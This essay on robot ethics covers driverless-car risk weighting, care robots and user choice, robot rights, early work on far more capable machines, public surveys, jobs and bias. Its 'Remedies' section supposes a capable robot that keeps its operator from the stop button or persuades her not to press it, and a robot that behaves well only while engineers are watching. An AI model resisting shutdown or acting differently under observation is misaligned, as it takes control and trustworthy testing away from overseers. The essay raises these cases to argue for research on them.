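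Alejandro Rosas, also writing in Poulsen and colleagues, thinks a simple rule will do for now: cars should follow the law in these cases instead of reasoning about them. Lawmakers could require cars to brake, stay in their lane if swerving would endanger someone else, and ignore people's age and status.

### Risk in ordinary driving

Awad and colleagues have a better reply, which is that cars also have to divide risk between people when a crash is only possible. This happens all the time. Suppose a driverless car passes a cyclist on a narrow road with traffic coming the other way. The table gives invented figures for serious injuries per 100 million such passes.

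| Gap between car and cyclist | Cyclists injured | Passengers injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 meters | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 1.3 meters | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 1.6 meters | 3 | 3 | 6 |

A company that puts its passengers first will choose a gap of 0.8 meters when its car passes a cyclist. A gap of 1.3 meters results in the fewest injuries, and protecting whoever faces the greatest risk requires 1.6. The car could also wait behind the cyclist until the road is clear, which is safer for both but delays everyone behind them. Every car that passes cyclists leaves some gap, so engineers make this choice even if they never think of it as ethical.

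In 2023 Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp published a method for planning a car's path that estimates, for each possible path, how likely the car is to hit each person and how badly it would hurt them. The method balances the total risk against the risk to the worst-off person and differences in risk between people, and it sets a maximum acceptable risk. They tested it in about 2,000 simulated traffic situations. The results depend on estimates of harm that are hard to check on real roads, and people still have to choose how much weight each consideration gets.

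In 2024 Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl published a representative survey in Germany that asked people to position a driverless car in everyday traffic. Participants were willing to accept some risk themselves to protect other road users, and they didn't simply keep as far as possible from a collision. The survey is more useful to an engineer than the Moral Machine, because cars actually face these choices.

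How a self-driving car should divide risk among road users is an important ethical problem, but solving it doesn't require a car that deliberates. Companies can decide how much weight to give each road user's risk before the car leaves the factory, and regulators can make them publish those weights.

### Choices that belong to the user

Sometimes neither the company nor the regulator should choose. In *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making*, Millar (2016) argues that designers act paternalistically when they build their own answer to a hard moral question into a machine without asking the person it affects. He imagines Mia, an alcoholic recovering at home from a broken pelvis, whose care robot refuses to bring her another drink, which she would have gotten herself if she could walk. In another case, a dying woman asks her doctor to turn off her implanted defibrillator,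 which Millar counts as a robot, so that it won't shock her painfully in her last moments, but the doctor refuses.

Millar doesn't think designers have to ask about everything. A patient who agrees to a course of treatment lets the nurse make many smaller decisions within it. Millar wants scrutiny to match the possible harm.

Millar also applies the argument to a car that must either hit a child who has fallen in front of a tunnel or kill its passenger by swerving into the wall. In a poll by the Open Roboethics initiative, 77 percent of participants said that engineers had no moral authority to decide what the car should do. They split almost evenly between leaving the decision to the passenger and leaving it to policymakers. The passenger may be entitled to sacrifice herself, but her right to sacrifice the child is much less clear. Millar's argument is strongest when the consequences fall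 mainly on the user, as they do for the dying woman.

Respecting the user's choice often takes less technology than overriding it. Before Mia leaves the hospital, her care team could warn her about drinking with her medication and ask how the robot should respond when she requests alcohol. The robot would then follow her instructions. She may want to change them after several drinks, so the team should also ask what the robot should do in that case.

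In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) argues that people should make certain decisions themselves because machines lack conscious experience, which matters for relationships and responsibility. A doctor who decides about a defibrillator can sit with the patient and answer for the decision in a way a machine can't.

### When machine ethics should come first

Before deployment, a robot needs some ability to weigh ethical considerations if it will regularly face conflicts between people's interests or values, nobody can settle these conflicts in advance or in time, and stopping would itself do serious harm. If the robot can stop safely, engineers should work on how it stops. If the decision can wait, the robot should ask someone.

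Even when all three conditions hold, the company must be able to show that the robot decides well. If experts can't agree on what a good decision would be, or testers can't check whether the robot makes one, people should keep doing the job. People the robot affects also need a way to challenge its decisions. *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (Aijaz, 2026) proposes five grounds for a challenge and a timeline of when developers can expect challenges. Laws are also necessary, because *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) found that people can turn a robot built to weigh ethics to unethical ends.

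Most of today's robots don't meet the three conditions. A robot vacuum can simply stop. A driverless taxi needs good perception, reliable brakes and published risk weights much more than it needs a theory of whom to hit. For these machines, work on moral reasoning mostly distracts from simpler remedies. A medication robot comes closer to meeting the conditions, because waiting can be dangerous and a nurse may not answer the phone.

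The case for building ethics into a robot is strongest for a home humanoid that takes spoken orders, because its owner may ask for almost anything and the model controlling it will respond somehow. Its maker should find out which orders it refuses before selling it. Limiting the force of its arm should come even earlier, because that protects people when the model misjudges a request, though it won't prevent the robot from gently handing a confused man a second dose of his pills.

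## Should questions about robot rights and far more capable robots wait?

If the owner of a home humanoid kicked it for bringing her the wrong pills, most people would worry about her temper or the repair bill, but some philosophers ask whether she could wrong the robot itself. Others worry that later models might become so capable that nobody could stop them. Neither worry has much to do with the robots now on sale, so people with limited time might reasonably leave both for later.

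### Attention as a scarce resource

EURON's *Roboethics Roadmap* (2006) postponed questions about robot rights and far more capable robots. Its contributors considered only what they could reasonably foresee within a decade, so they called it premature to discuss consciousness, free will or a sense of dignity in robots. For the same reason, they didn't examine whether people owe robots the respect they owe human workers. EURON's plan for robotics research looked 20 years ahead, twice as far as the roadmap.

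The philosopher Alfred Nordmann gave a general argument for this kind of restraint in *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007). He wrote mainly about nanotechnology and human enhancement, but one of his examples is the claim that if intelligent machines come to act more and more for themselves, then we need to change criminal law to hold them responsible. People who make this claim use something that may never happen as a reason to act now. Nordmann objected that ethical concern is scarce, and that people who devote it to incredible futures have less for the technologies already changing their lives.

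To show how the "if" disappears, he used the minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralyzed patients spell words by concentrating. Patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, patients might communicate about as fast as natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Speech at 150 words a minute takes about 6,000 bits a minute, at eight bits a letter. Two measurements aren't enough to tell whether the speed was multiplying or rising by a fixed amount. Patients would reach 6,000 bits a minute in about 2013 if the speed kept multiplying by 20 every four years, but in about 2630 if it kept rising by 38 bits every four years.

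In 2023, three years after the forecast date, two American teams reported brain implants that let people who had lost their speech produce 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. Nordmann was right to distrust the forecast, but it would have been wrong to dismiss the whole subject.

Another claim that Nordmann criticized has held up better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence is making a big assumption. Nordmann replied that people shouldn't take a possibility seriously merely because they can't rule it out. He was right to criticize the reasoning, but AI systems now prove famous mathematical conjectures and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, and 2050 is still more than 20 years away.

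Guglielmo Tamburrini argued that ethicists should discuss a long-term goal, however distant, if it gives researchers feasible next steps, because such goals shape research today. His example was RoboCup, a competition whose long-term goal is a robot soccer team that beats the human world champions. This may take decades or longer, but each tournament gives engineers something achievable to work on, such as better teamwork or vision. The prospect of conscious robots, or of robots with fundamental rights, had not generated any such steps, so he left it out. Nordmann suggested a similar test, whether a scenario underpins research that someone is already funding.

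The results of these tests have changed since the two philosophers proposed them. Investors now fund work on general-purpose humanoids, and leading AI companies openly aim to build systems that outperform people, so far more capable robots pass both tests. Conscious robots mostly don't, because hardly anyone is trying to build one, though a company might conceivably build one by accident.

### Robot rights and people harmed now

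Some critics think the question of robot rights is confused, not just premature. Birhane and van Dijk (2020) argue in *Robot Rights?* that a robot isn't the kind of thing anyone could grant or deny rights to. In their view, human beings are living bodies that make sense of the world by acting in it with other people, and tools are part of how they do so. They see robots as similar to a blind man's cane, which extends his body but isn't a companion.

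They also argue that the debate draws concern away from people machines already harm. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, who uses a wheelchair, described how a Starship delivery robot had trapped her in the road by blocking the ramp to the sidewalk. They write that asking whether the robot has a right to use public space is like protecting the gun instead of the victim.

Ackerman's case shows that the harm is real, but not that philosophers had distracted anyone from it. The University of Pittsburgh paused its tests of the robots over safety, without first having to settle what a robot is. Birhane and van Dijk don't measure how much attention the debate takes from other problems. A philosopher who stopped writing about robot consciousness might write about animal consciousness instead, rather than about curb ramps. Their argument is stronger when applied to public attention. They contrast Sophia,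 a humanlike robot that fits the popular idea of an intelligent machine but has rudimentary abilities, with the Roomba, which affects far more people by mapping their homes.

A better example of the danger is Pennsylvania's 2020 law that legalized delivery robots and classed them as pedestrians. Nobody thought the robots deserved this status for their own sake, and it mainly benefits the companies that run them. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, argue that the best legal analogy for robot rights is corporate rights, which in their view have undermined workers, consumers and voters. They fear that robot rights would likewise protect companies from accountability.

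This is a good reason to reject any legal status that frees an owner from liability, since an injured person who had to sue the robot instead might find that it had no money. But it isn't a reason to reject every protection. A rule against torturing robots, for example, would give their makers no defense in court. The MIT Press Reader's *2020* points out that granting one right doesn't mean granting them all, and mentions a French proposal to give domestic social robots a right to privacy to protect the family's data. Giving the right to the family would protect the data more simply.

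### Standing through relationships or behavior

Some people who want to start early don't expect robots to become conscious. People usually decide how to treat a being by first asking whether it has some property, such as the ability to suffer. David Gunkel, a communication scholar, and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh start from people's relationships with it instead. Gunkel observes that people have used such requirements to exclude slaves, women and foreigners. He thinks it reasonable to ask about the moral standing of a robot that shares someone's home and emotional life, even if it has no feelings.

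Birhane and van Dijk answer that putting robots on a list with slaves and women demeans the people on the list. Slavery wronged people by using them as instruments, and a robot is an instrument. The relational view also makes moral standing too easy to create. A toy company can strengthen a child's attachment by having the toy act dismayed when she puts it away, but it would be strange if this gave the toy a stronger claim on her. And a man keeps his claim to decent treatment even if everybody shuns him.

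Even opponents of robot rights have thought the question should be examined soon. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in 2010 that robots should be slaves, so that concern for them would never distract people from human well-being. In 2012 she, Gunkel and Steve Torrance still called it urgent for moral philosophers to examine machines' possible claims, in the foreword to a conference volume that includes Ruffo's *The robot, a stranger to ethics* (2012).

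Danaher argues in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* that if a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being that people widely agree has moral status, they should give it the same status. Suppose a robot dog whimpers when someone hits it, limps afterward, avoids that person for weeks, and acts like a real dog in most other ways. Its owner would then have much the same duties toward it as toward a real dog. She might need a good reason to damage it, erase its memories or even switch it off.

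Danaher accepts that the ability to feel may be what ultimately matters, but says people can only infer it from what they observe, as they do with another person's pain. He doesn't claim that behavior is all there is to a mind. He thinks the threshold may be quite low and that robots may soon cross it, if they haven't already.

*Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020) replies that the strongest version of Danaher's theory relies on inference to the best explanation. This makes a robot's construction relevant, because the same behavior can have different explanations. We share enough biology with dogs to be fairly confident that a real dog whimpers because it is hurt, but a robot dog may whimper because a programmer connected a pressure sensor to a recording.

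Purrble is a plush toy that seems anxious but runs on a simple counter. Danaher could say that one or two signs of anxiety fall far short of an animal's behavior. He could also say that the counter is itself evidence, because he counts any observable pattern as behavior, including the workings of a brain. But if investigators may open the toy and read its program, then what happens inside does matter, which makes his view more plausible but much less distinctive than it first appears.

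### Laws and habits that form early

Someone who doubts all of these theories may still want to start early, because customs and laws can become difficult to change before anyone knows the facts. This is the Collingridge dilemma applied to moral status. The usual cautionary example is factory farming, which companies built to produce cheap meat while few people took the suffering of chickens seriously, and which is now very expensive to change.

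Waiting doesn't keep the question of robot rights open everywhere, because some lawmakers have already taken positions on legal personhood. A draft report to the European Parliament in May 2016 suggested making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. In 2017 Parliament asked the European Commission to consider the idea. More than 150 experts objected the following year, and the Commission didn't adopt it. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against legal personhood for artificial intelligence.

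But the argument also applies to mistaken protections, which can become hard to reverse too. If people learn to treat home robots as members of the family, they may hesitate to switch off a dangerous one. The argument supports research and easily reversible customs much better than it supports early legislation. Protecting robots is also less urgent than protecting chickens, because full-size humanoids are still scarce and there is no strong evidence that any of them feels anything.

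Speculation can also be useful before there is anything to decide. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* draws on the history of environmental ethics to argue that speculation can bring out neglected values and let people raise questions that would otherwise go unasked. Similarly, Nordmann does not object to imagined cases that help people understand themselves, as long as nobody mistakes them for forecasts.

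### A small chance of a very large harm

The case for early work on far more capable robots rests on the size of what could go wrong. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that such machines will one day kill 100 million people, and that a $50 million research program would reduce this chance by a thousandth of its size, from 1 percent to 0.999 percent. In expectation the program would save

0.01 × 0.001 × 100,000,000 = 1,000 lives.

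Suppose the same money, spent on safety guards and training for today's robots, would save 100 lives. The research would then do ten times as much expected good, even though the disaster will probably never happen.

All these numbers are invented, and the thousandth is the hardest to defend. If the program reduced the chance by only a hundred-thousandth of its size, it would save an expected 10 lives, and the guards would be the better purchase. No experiment could distinguish these two cases, whereas a safety inspector can go back to the factory and count injuries. The program could even do harm, for instance by making a dangerous robot seem safe enough to sell.

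Still, Nordmann's criticism doesn't apply to this calculation, which includes the "if" as a 1 percent probability that anyone who thinks it too high can lower. It applies to people who worry about the 100 million deaths without multiplying by the probability. An advocate of early work also needs to name a project that would plausibly change the odds, since a large possible harm doesn't justify funding research that wouldn't affect it.

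Much of the danger from very capable machines comes from software, which could do harm through computer networks without a robot body. Robots would add a further danger if they could do all the work in the power stations, mines and chip factories on which advanced AI depends. People still run these sites and could refuse to keep them going, a check that such robots would remove. Governments could decide now which sites must keep enough trained people to run them or shut them down. Those people would also be useful if a storm or a software fault disabled the machines.

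### How the ten-year horizon held up

The Roadmap's horizon ended in 2016, a decade ago. The table compares some of what its contributors postponed or expected with what happened.

| In the 2006 Roadmap | By 2016 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Postponed: consciousness, dignity and rights | No good evidence of conscious robots, but a proposal for "electronic persons" | Still no good evidence in robots, but laws against AI personhood and a company rule against cruelty to software |
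| Postponed: robots' own artificial ethics | Laboratory demonstrations | Robots run on language models that answer moral questions, though they often behave badly |
| Expected: humanoids helping in homes, hospitals and offices | SoftBank's Pepper greeted customers in shops | About 7,000 full-size models sold for commercial and professional work in 2025, often with remote operators |
| Expected: robot cleaners, babysitters and handymen | Millions of robot vacuums, little else | Tens of millions of simple domestic robots a year, but no general handyman |
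| Expected: autonomous road vehicles | Public trials with safety drivers | Paid driverless rides in many cities |
| Expected: humanoid soldiers in cities | None in regular service | Small flying drones by the million, with humanoids still marginal |
| Expected: robot toys as children's friends | Sony had stopped making and repairing its robot dog AIBO, and some owners held funerals for theirs | Toys that hold conversations using language models |

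The contributors were right that robots wouldn't become conscious within ten years, but their list of near-term developments was less reliable. It included robot babysitters and handymen, which have hardly arrived in 20 years. They had set aside legal status for robots, which reached the European Parliament in ten years. They had estimated what robots would be able to do, but politicians and companies can act on what people believe about robots, and those beliefs don't change at the same pace as the robots' abilities.

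Granting a robot citizenship can be an ethical problem even if the robot isn't conscious. Danaher gives the example of Saudi Arabia, which granted citizenship to the robot Sophia in October 2017, in what many people considered a marketing stunt. Bryson called it insulting because the country didn't recognize the full rights of many people living there, particularly women and migrant workers.

Focusing on the near term doesn't guarantee that people will notice existing harm, and the contributors also overlooked some. EURON described robotics as a science that had not yet had to deal with "dramatic situations", although a factory robot had killed a worker at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979.

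The largest recent change concerns software rather than robots. On October 8, 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its Claude models, effective November 12. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that the rule applies only in extreme cases, not to ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he later called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

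Suleyman's objection concerns what companies teach their models, while the ban covers how customers behave. The two aren't fully separate, since a later model may learn about the ban from its training text. But a company could forbid cruelty and still train its models to accept being switched off. The dispute may soon reach robots, because researchers already use Claude models to control them. If a humanoid ran on one, a customer who tormented it for hours might be violating the ban.

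### Remedies for near and distant problems

Near and distant problems compete less if the same work helps with both. In 2006 EURON recommended that humanoids have flight recorders, identification numbers, encryption, and controls that let operators limit the robots' autonomy. These were meant to address ordinary problems such as unpredictable behavior and theft of control. All four measures would also help people supervise much more capable machines, whose accidents would probably be at least as hard to investigate as those of today's robots.

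Honest design may be another shared remedy. In 2015 the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza proposed designing machines to provoke emotional reactions that fit the machines' moral status. A toy that feels nothing shouldn't beg a child not to leave. This protects the child now, and would make it easier to take signs of suffering seriously if a machine that could suffer ever appeared.

But some remedies stop working as robots become more capable. A stop button is enough for a machine that does nothing to prevent someone from pressing it. A robot that could predict when its operator was about to press the button, and had some reason to keep going, might keep her away from it or persuade her not to use it. Tests could fail too, because engineers normally assume that a robot behaves the same way in the laboratory as in a kitchen, and a robot that could tell the difference might behave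 well only while they were watching. Research on these failures has to begin before such robots are common, though it would do little for people who use simple robots such as vacuums.

Other remedies help only with today's problems. A narrower delivery robot that waits away from the curb ramp would let a wheelchair user get home, but it wouldn't help people learn to control a superhuman machine. That limitation gives a city no reason to delay the redesign.

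Measures that make a robot safer might also wrong it, if it had interests of its own. To keep a robot under control, its maker may want to record everything it does, restore an earlier version of its memory after a fault, and switch it off at the first sign of trouble. Since there is no strong evidence that any robot today has interests, safety should take priority, and legal rights for robots can wait. Makers could still save a copy of a robot's memory before erasing it, where storage is cheap and the owner's privacy allows. Privacy will often rule this out for home robots, because their memories contain many pictures of the people who live there.

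## Who should set the order, and whose problems are left out?

Roboticists, philosophers and officials have written most of the lists of ethical problems with robots. The people who live and work with robots have had much less say, and some of their problems may rank low because nobody asked them. Two candidates are lost work and robots that treat some groups of people worse than others.

### The Dagstuhl list

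In September 2023 a group of researchers spent a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science center in Germany, planning a roadmap for responsible robotics. In the version published in 2025, Araiza-Illan and colleagues say that robots must respect people's dignity, autonomy, privacy and safety. They add that responsible robotics should promote trust, fairness, accountability and sustainability, and they derive transparency, understandability and predictability from these. The group did not attempt a "priority or hierarchical ordering". *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, by Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues, reports that the group's members did vote repeatedly on which concepts to include.

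Leaving values unranked is defensible because their importance depends on the situation. In a warehouse, tracking where people are helps robots avoid them, but it also lets managers see who is working slowly. Araiza-Illan and colleagues note that workers may mind their managers seeing this data more than the robot supplier seeing it. A general rule that safety outranks privacy wouldn't help much here, since the company could keep the tracking and stop managers from seeing the data.

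However, the roadmap does sort research topics by urgency. Its 12 most urgent gaps include teaching responsible robotics, reporting irresponsible incidents and creating a market for second-hand robots. Employment isn't listed among these or the less urgent gaps, although the text mentions that a cleaning robot may take away jobs people depend on. The roadmap doesn't explain what makes a gap urgent, so a reader can't tell whether the group considered employment and rejected it or had nobody there who studies it.

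Working out how to settle conflicts between values is also on the urgent list, but Araiza-Illan and colleagues expect progress on it only in the long term. Until then, whoever pays for the research or the product will usually settle them. *Business and ethical concerns in domestic Conversational Generative AI-empowered multi-robot systems* (2024), which reports on two workshops, raises the same worry about home robots, since their ranking of goals could easily follow corporate objectives instead of users' concerns.

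Voting on a complete order might not remove this power. Suppose three equally large groups rank three problems as follows.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Injury | Privacy | Lost work |
| Householders | Privacy | Lost work | Injury |
| Factory workers | Lost work | Injury | Privacy |

Two of the three groups put injury above privacy, two put privacy above lost work, and two put lost work above injury. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, known as Condorcet's paradox. If the chair has the groups choose between injury and privacy first, and then between the winner and lost work, lost work wins. If she starts with privacy and lost work, injury wins. She can make any of the three problems win by choosing the order of the votes.

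It seems reasonable for a group like the one at Dagstuhl not to rank values for everyone. But it should explain why it calls a research topic urgent, because funders may treat its list of topics as instructions.

### What experts notice

Araiza-Illan and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly represent rich Western countries. All 31 give addresses in Europe, North America or Australia, while most of the world's new industrial robots go to factories in China. They also say that they didn't cover some legal aspects, and that future roadmaps urgently need a wider range of views.

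Adding experts from more countries would only partly solve the problem. Philippe Goujon and Stephen Rainey of the university in Namur, Belgium, criticized the reliance on experts as part of the ETICA project, which had itself used an expert workshop to help rank emerging technologies. According to CORDIS's summary of their argument, experts see the problems that their training has prepared them to see, and these may not match the ones other people feel. For example, a lawyer looks for a breach of data protection law, while a resident is bothered that the robot comes in without knocking.

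ETICA recommended that experts supply the background for a discussion, that the public help determine the issues, and that this process start when researchers plan a project. Consultation often happens so late that it serves only to approve a decision already made.

Roboticists are an obvious choice to set the order because they know what robots can do. But *Exploring the ethical sensitivity of Ph.D. students in robotics* (2024) reports that robotics has paid little or no attention to ethical sensitivity, the ability to recognize ethical issues and see that they matter. Researchers have studied it widely in health care and business. Regulators can at least be held to account for their priorities, but they tend to follow existing law. ETICA's legal team found that EU legal documents hardly reflected the implications of the new technologies.

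Ethicists and the public sometimes agree. Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, surveyed ordinary adults and ethics experts about a robot that helps an older person sort pills. The experts applied several formal theories, while the ordinary adults said what they thought was right. The ordinary adults were cautious about letting the robot deceive someone who was sorting the pills badly, as were the experts when they applied most of the theories.

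### Polls about care

The best-known European poll on robots is Eurobarometer 382. In 2012 its interviewers questioned 26,751 people aged 15 and over in the 27 countries then in the EU, according to *Robot Shift from Industrial Production to Social Reproduction*. They asked where robots should be used as a priority and where they should be banned. Only 23 percent of respondents had a negative view of robots, but 60 percent wanted to ban them from the care of children, elderly people and disabled people, as Wachsmuth (2018) reports in *Robots Like Me*.

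That answer is hard to interpret, because someone who objected only to robot nannies had no way to say so. In a later citizen consultation described in Robotics & Innovation's *Paranoid about androids*, participants found robot care more acceptable for older people and patients with dementia than for children. The Eurobarometer surveys also described a robot to people before asking for their opinions. *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, by Gnambs and Appel, lists the examples as a factory co-worker, a robot cleaner and a machine for dangerous work such as rescue. None of these would help people imagine a robot that reminds someone to drink water.

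Later surveys replaced the question about bans with one about comfort, so they can't show whether support for a ban has changed.

| Survey | People asked | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurobarometer, 2012 | 26,751 in the EU | Where should robots be banned? | 60% chose care |
| Eurobarometer, 2014 | 26,792 in the same countries | How comfortable are you with robots providing services and companionship to elderly and infirm people, from 0 to 9? | Average of 3.4 |
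| Eurobarometer, 2017 | 26,853 in the same countries | The same | Average of 3.3 |
| Company survey, 2026 | Over 1,000 British adults | Who should care for sick, elderly and young people? | 82% wanted humans |

The last figure comes from TechRadar's *Ask people if they want to be cared for by a robot*. Also in 2026, the technology company Hexagon published a global survey in which 68 percent of adults wanted robots to lift heavy things but only 12 percent would choose one to provide care. Lifting a patient out of bed is both heavy lifting and care, so the answers depend partly on what people count as care. Hexagon has a commercial interest in the subject, though this result is unfavorable to care robots.

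Opinions about robots at work changed more. On the same scale from 0 to 9, people's average comfort with a robot assisting them at work fell from 5.1 in 2012 to 4.2 in 2017, with almost all of the fall after 2014. Comfort with surgery by a robot rose slightly, from 2.9 to 3.2. The next large survey, in 2024, asked about robots and artificial intelligence together. Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) reports that 62 percent viewed their use at work positively, while 74 percent supported a ban on fully automated decisions. Since the question covered chatbots as well as robot arms, the 62 percent doesn't show that opinions of robots have recovered.

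None of these polls asked which ethical problem is most urgent. In 2012, 64 percent of British respondents named military and security work as a priority for robots, more than named any other area, according to Robohub's *What does the UK public think about robots?* They may have been thinking of bomb disposal, so this hardly shows that they were unconcerned about autonomous weapons.

### Surveys that compare the problems

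A few studies do compare ethical problems. In *Public perception of socially assistive robots for healthcare in the EU* (Aymerich-Franch and Gómez, 2024), 1,092 people rated how much 26 functions of care robots threatened six values. On a scale from 1 to 5, no function's median rating was above the midpoint of 3. The median was 3 for privacy on eight functions, safety and accountability on four each, autonomy on two, fairness on one and societal well-being on none.

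This count depends on which functions are on the list, so it isn't quite a ranking of the problems. If half of them involve collecting data, privacy will come up often. Fairness came up only for a robot that turns people away from a building, one of the few functions where unequal treatment is easy to picture. The participants were also young, with an average age of 28, and only one was over 65.

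Etemad-Sajadi, Soussan and Schöpfer (2022), in *How Ethical Issues Raised by Human–Robot Interaction can Impact the Intention*, showed 341 people a video of the humanoid Pepper serving customers. The most important ethical issue for them was the replacement of workers, but social cues, trust and safety had the most influence on whether they intended to use such a robot. A company that looks only at what its customers buy could therefore conclude that they don't care about jobs.

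The people in both earlier studies were imagining robots. For *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people* (2020), Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues instead surveyed younger adults who had just handled robot pets. These adults worried more about whether poorer people could afford the robots than about deception or treating old people like children, although philosophers write much more about the last two problems.

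### People who would receive the care

*The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* reports that people who depend on care are less opposed to care robots than other people are. People who need help every day may be comparing the robot with waiting for a nurse or being washed by a stranger, while healthy people compare it with an ideal caregiver. Or people who need care may have learned to expect little.

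Relatives may judge care robots differently from the people receiving care. The Arab family caregivers interviewed for *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* objected strongly to robots looking after their older relatives. They feared malfunctions and loneliness, and many saw care as a duty that a family shouldn't hand to a machine. If a family couldn't manage, they preferred a nursing home, because people work there. These interviews can't show what the older relatives wanted. A care home that asks only the families could easily misjudge what residents want, but a resident with advanced dementia may not be able to say.

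Different groups can judge different parts of a problem. Suppose a care home is considering a robot that lifts people out of bed. Engineers should estimate how often it will drop someone. Residents know best whether being lifted by a machine is worse than waiting 40 minutes for two assistants, and the assistants know what the lifting does to their backs. If the robot would help the residents but eliminate two assistants' jobs, none of these groups can fairly decide alone whether to use it. Elected officials, or regulators answerable to them, then have to decide how much protection the assistants get.

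This arrangement is slower than asking a committee of experts, and the people with the most at stake often have the least free time. The home would have to consult residents and assistants before it signs a contract, and pay them for their time.

### Are Japanese people fonder of robots?

Culture is another reason one group's order may not suit everyone, and Japan is the usual example. Capurro reprints an abstract in which Naho Kitano attributes Japan's favorable view of robots to animism, the belief that objects can have a spirit, and to *rinri*, the Japanese idea of ethics. If she is right, Japanese people might worry less than Europeans about attachment to a machine.

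Surveys give this only weak support. In a 2007 comparison of attitudes towards robots in seven countries by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, the Japanese participants were not especially positive and the Americans were the most positive. Many participants came from universities or online groups, including one for owners of the robot dog AIBO, so the study is a poor guide to whole countries. It still counts against the idea that any survey would readily show a Japanese love of robots.

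Policy could explain part of what visitors to Japan notice. *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2026) mentions the shortage of care workers and the subsidies for care robots. A nursing home may therefore own a robot because it was cheap and the home could not fill its night shifts.

Nationality explains little of the variation in Europeans' views of robots. Gnambs and Appel found an average approval of 6.8 out of 9 in Denmark and about 5 in Greece, but differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation between people. Most of the disagreement was among people in the same country. This doesn't settle anything about Japan, but it is a reason to ask the people in a particular care home what they think, whatever country it is in.

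### Robots and jobs

The share of people who think a robot or artificial intelligence could do at least part of their job also varies by country. In 2017 it was 62 percent in Bulgaria and 31 percent in Malta, according to *Digital divide, skills and perceptions on digitalisation in the European Union*. These answers are fears or guesses, but economists have tried to measure what happened to jobs when robots arrived.

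In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied 722 local labor markets in the United States from 1990 to 2007. They estimated each place's exposure to robots from the industries it already had and how quickly the same industries adopted robots in Europe. They didn't use local robot counts because a factory may buy robots when business is booming or when it is in trouble. One more robot per 1,000 workers reduced the share of people with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 percent. Among roughly 200 million working-age Americans, that is about 400,000 jobs. The effect was about twice as large in the places where the robots were installed, since people elsewhere gained from cheaper goods.

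Studies of other countries have often produced different results. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels looked at 17 countries over a similar period and found that robots raised productivity without significantly reducing total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of employment fell. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that new jobs in services offset job losses in manufacturing. Many workers stayed with their employer in a different role, and the burden fell more on young people, who had fewer factory jobs to enter. Daisuke Adachi and colleagues found that cheaper robots increased employment in Japan.

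Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare. According to Michael Koch and colleagues, Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots created jobs, while those that didn't adopt them lost jobs. Suppose one firm buys robots, wins customers and grows from 100 workers to 110, while its competitor shrinks from 100 to 85. A researcher who studied only the first firm would conclude that robots create jobs, but the two firms together have lost five. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Claire Lelarge found this pattern in France, where robot adopters grew but total employment in their industries fell.

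The German results suggest that institutions explain part of the remaining difference. German workers have strong unions and elected works councils, which can bargain over retraining before a company installs the machines. If that is the reason, governments and employers can do something about job loss from robots.

Newer evidence from China is more worrying. Osea Giuntella and colleagues found that workers in areas more exposed to robots were less likely to have a job and earned less per hour. In the United States, The New York Times reported in October 2025 on internal Amazon documents in which the company's robotics team hoped to avoid hiring more than 600,000 people by 2033. Jobs lost this way are easy to miss because nobody is fired. Amazon said the documents were incomplete and didn't represent its overall hiring plans.

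Robot arms and warehouse machines currently matter far more here than humanoids do. Even if every full-size humanoid sold for commercial and professional work in 2025 had replaced a worker, the total would be only about 7,000 jobs worldwide.

Roboethics lists may leave out employment because economists already study it, and a philosopher probably can't add much to an estimate of job losses. But *Where Are We At?* (Callari, Oostveen and colleagues, 2023) found that most ethical debate about the future of industry centers on a jobless society, while researchers have hardly explored the questions that shop-floor workers face. Better unemployment forecasts won't answer these questions, which include what managers do with performance data and whether someone who is comfortable with routine work must now do something creative to keep his job.

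### Robots that treat people unequally

Unequal treatment gets even less attention. ETICA's gender researchers reviewed more than 100 publications on emerging technologies and found minimal attention to gender in the robotics literature. In the 2024 workshops on home robots, only 8 to 10 percent of the ethical concerns participants raised were about diversity.

In 2022 Andrew Hundt and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm that relied on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text from the internet. They gave it blocks showing photographs of faces and orders such as to put the criminal in a box. The right response was to do nothing, because nobody can identify a criminal from a portrait. The robot often carried out the order, and it chose Black men as criminals about 10 percent more often than white men. It also tended to pick women as homemakers and Latino men as janitors.

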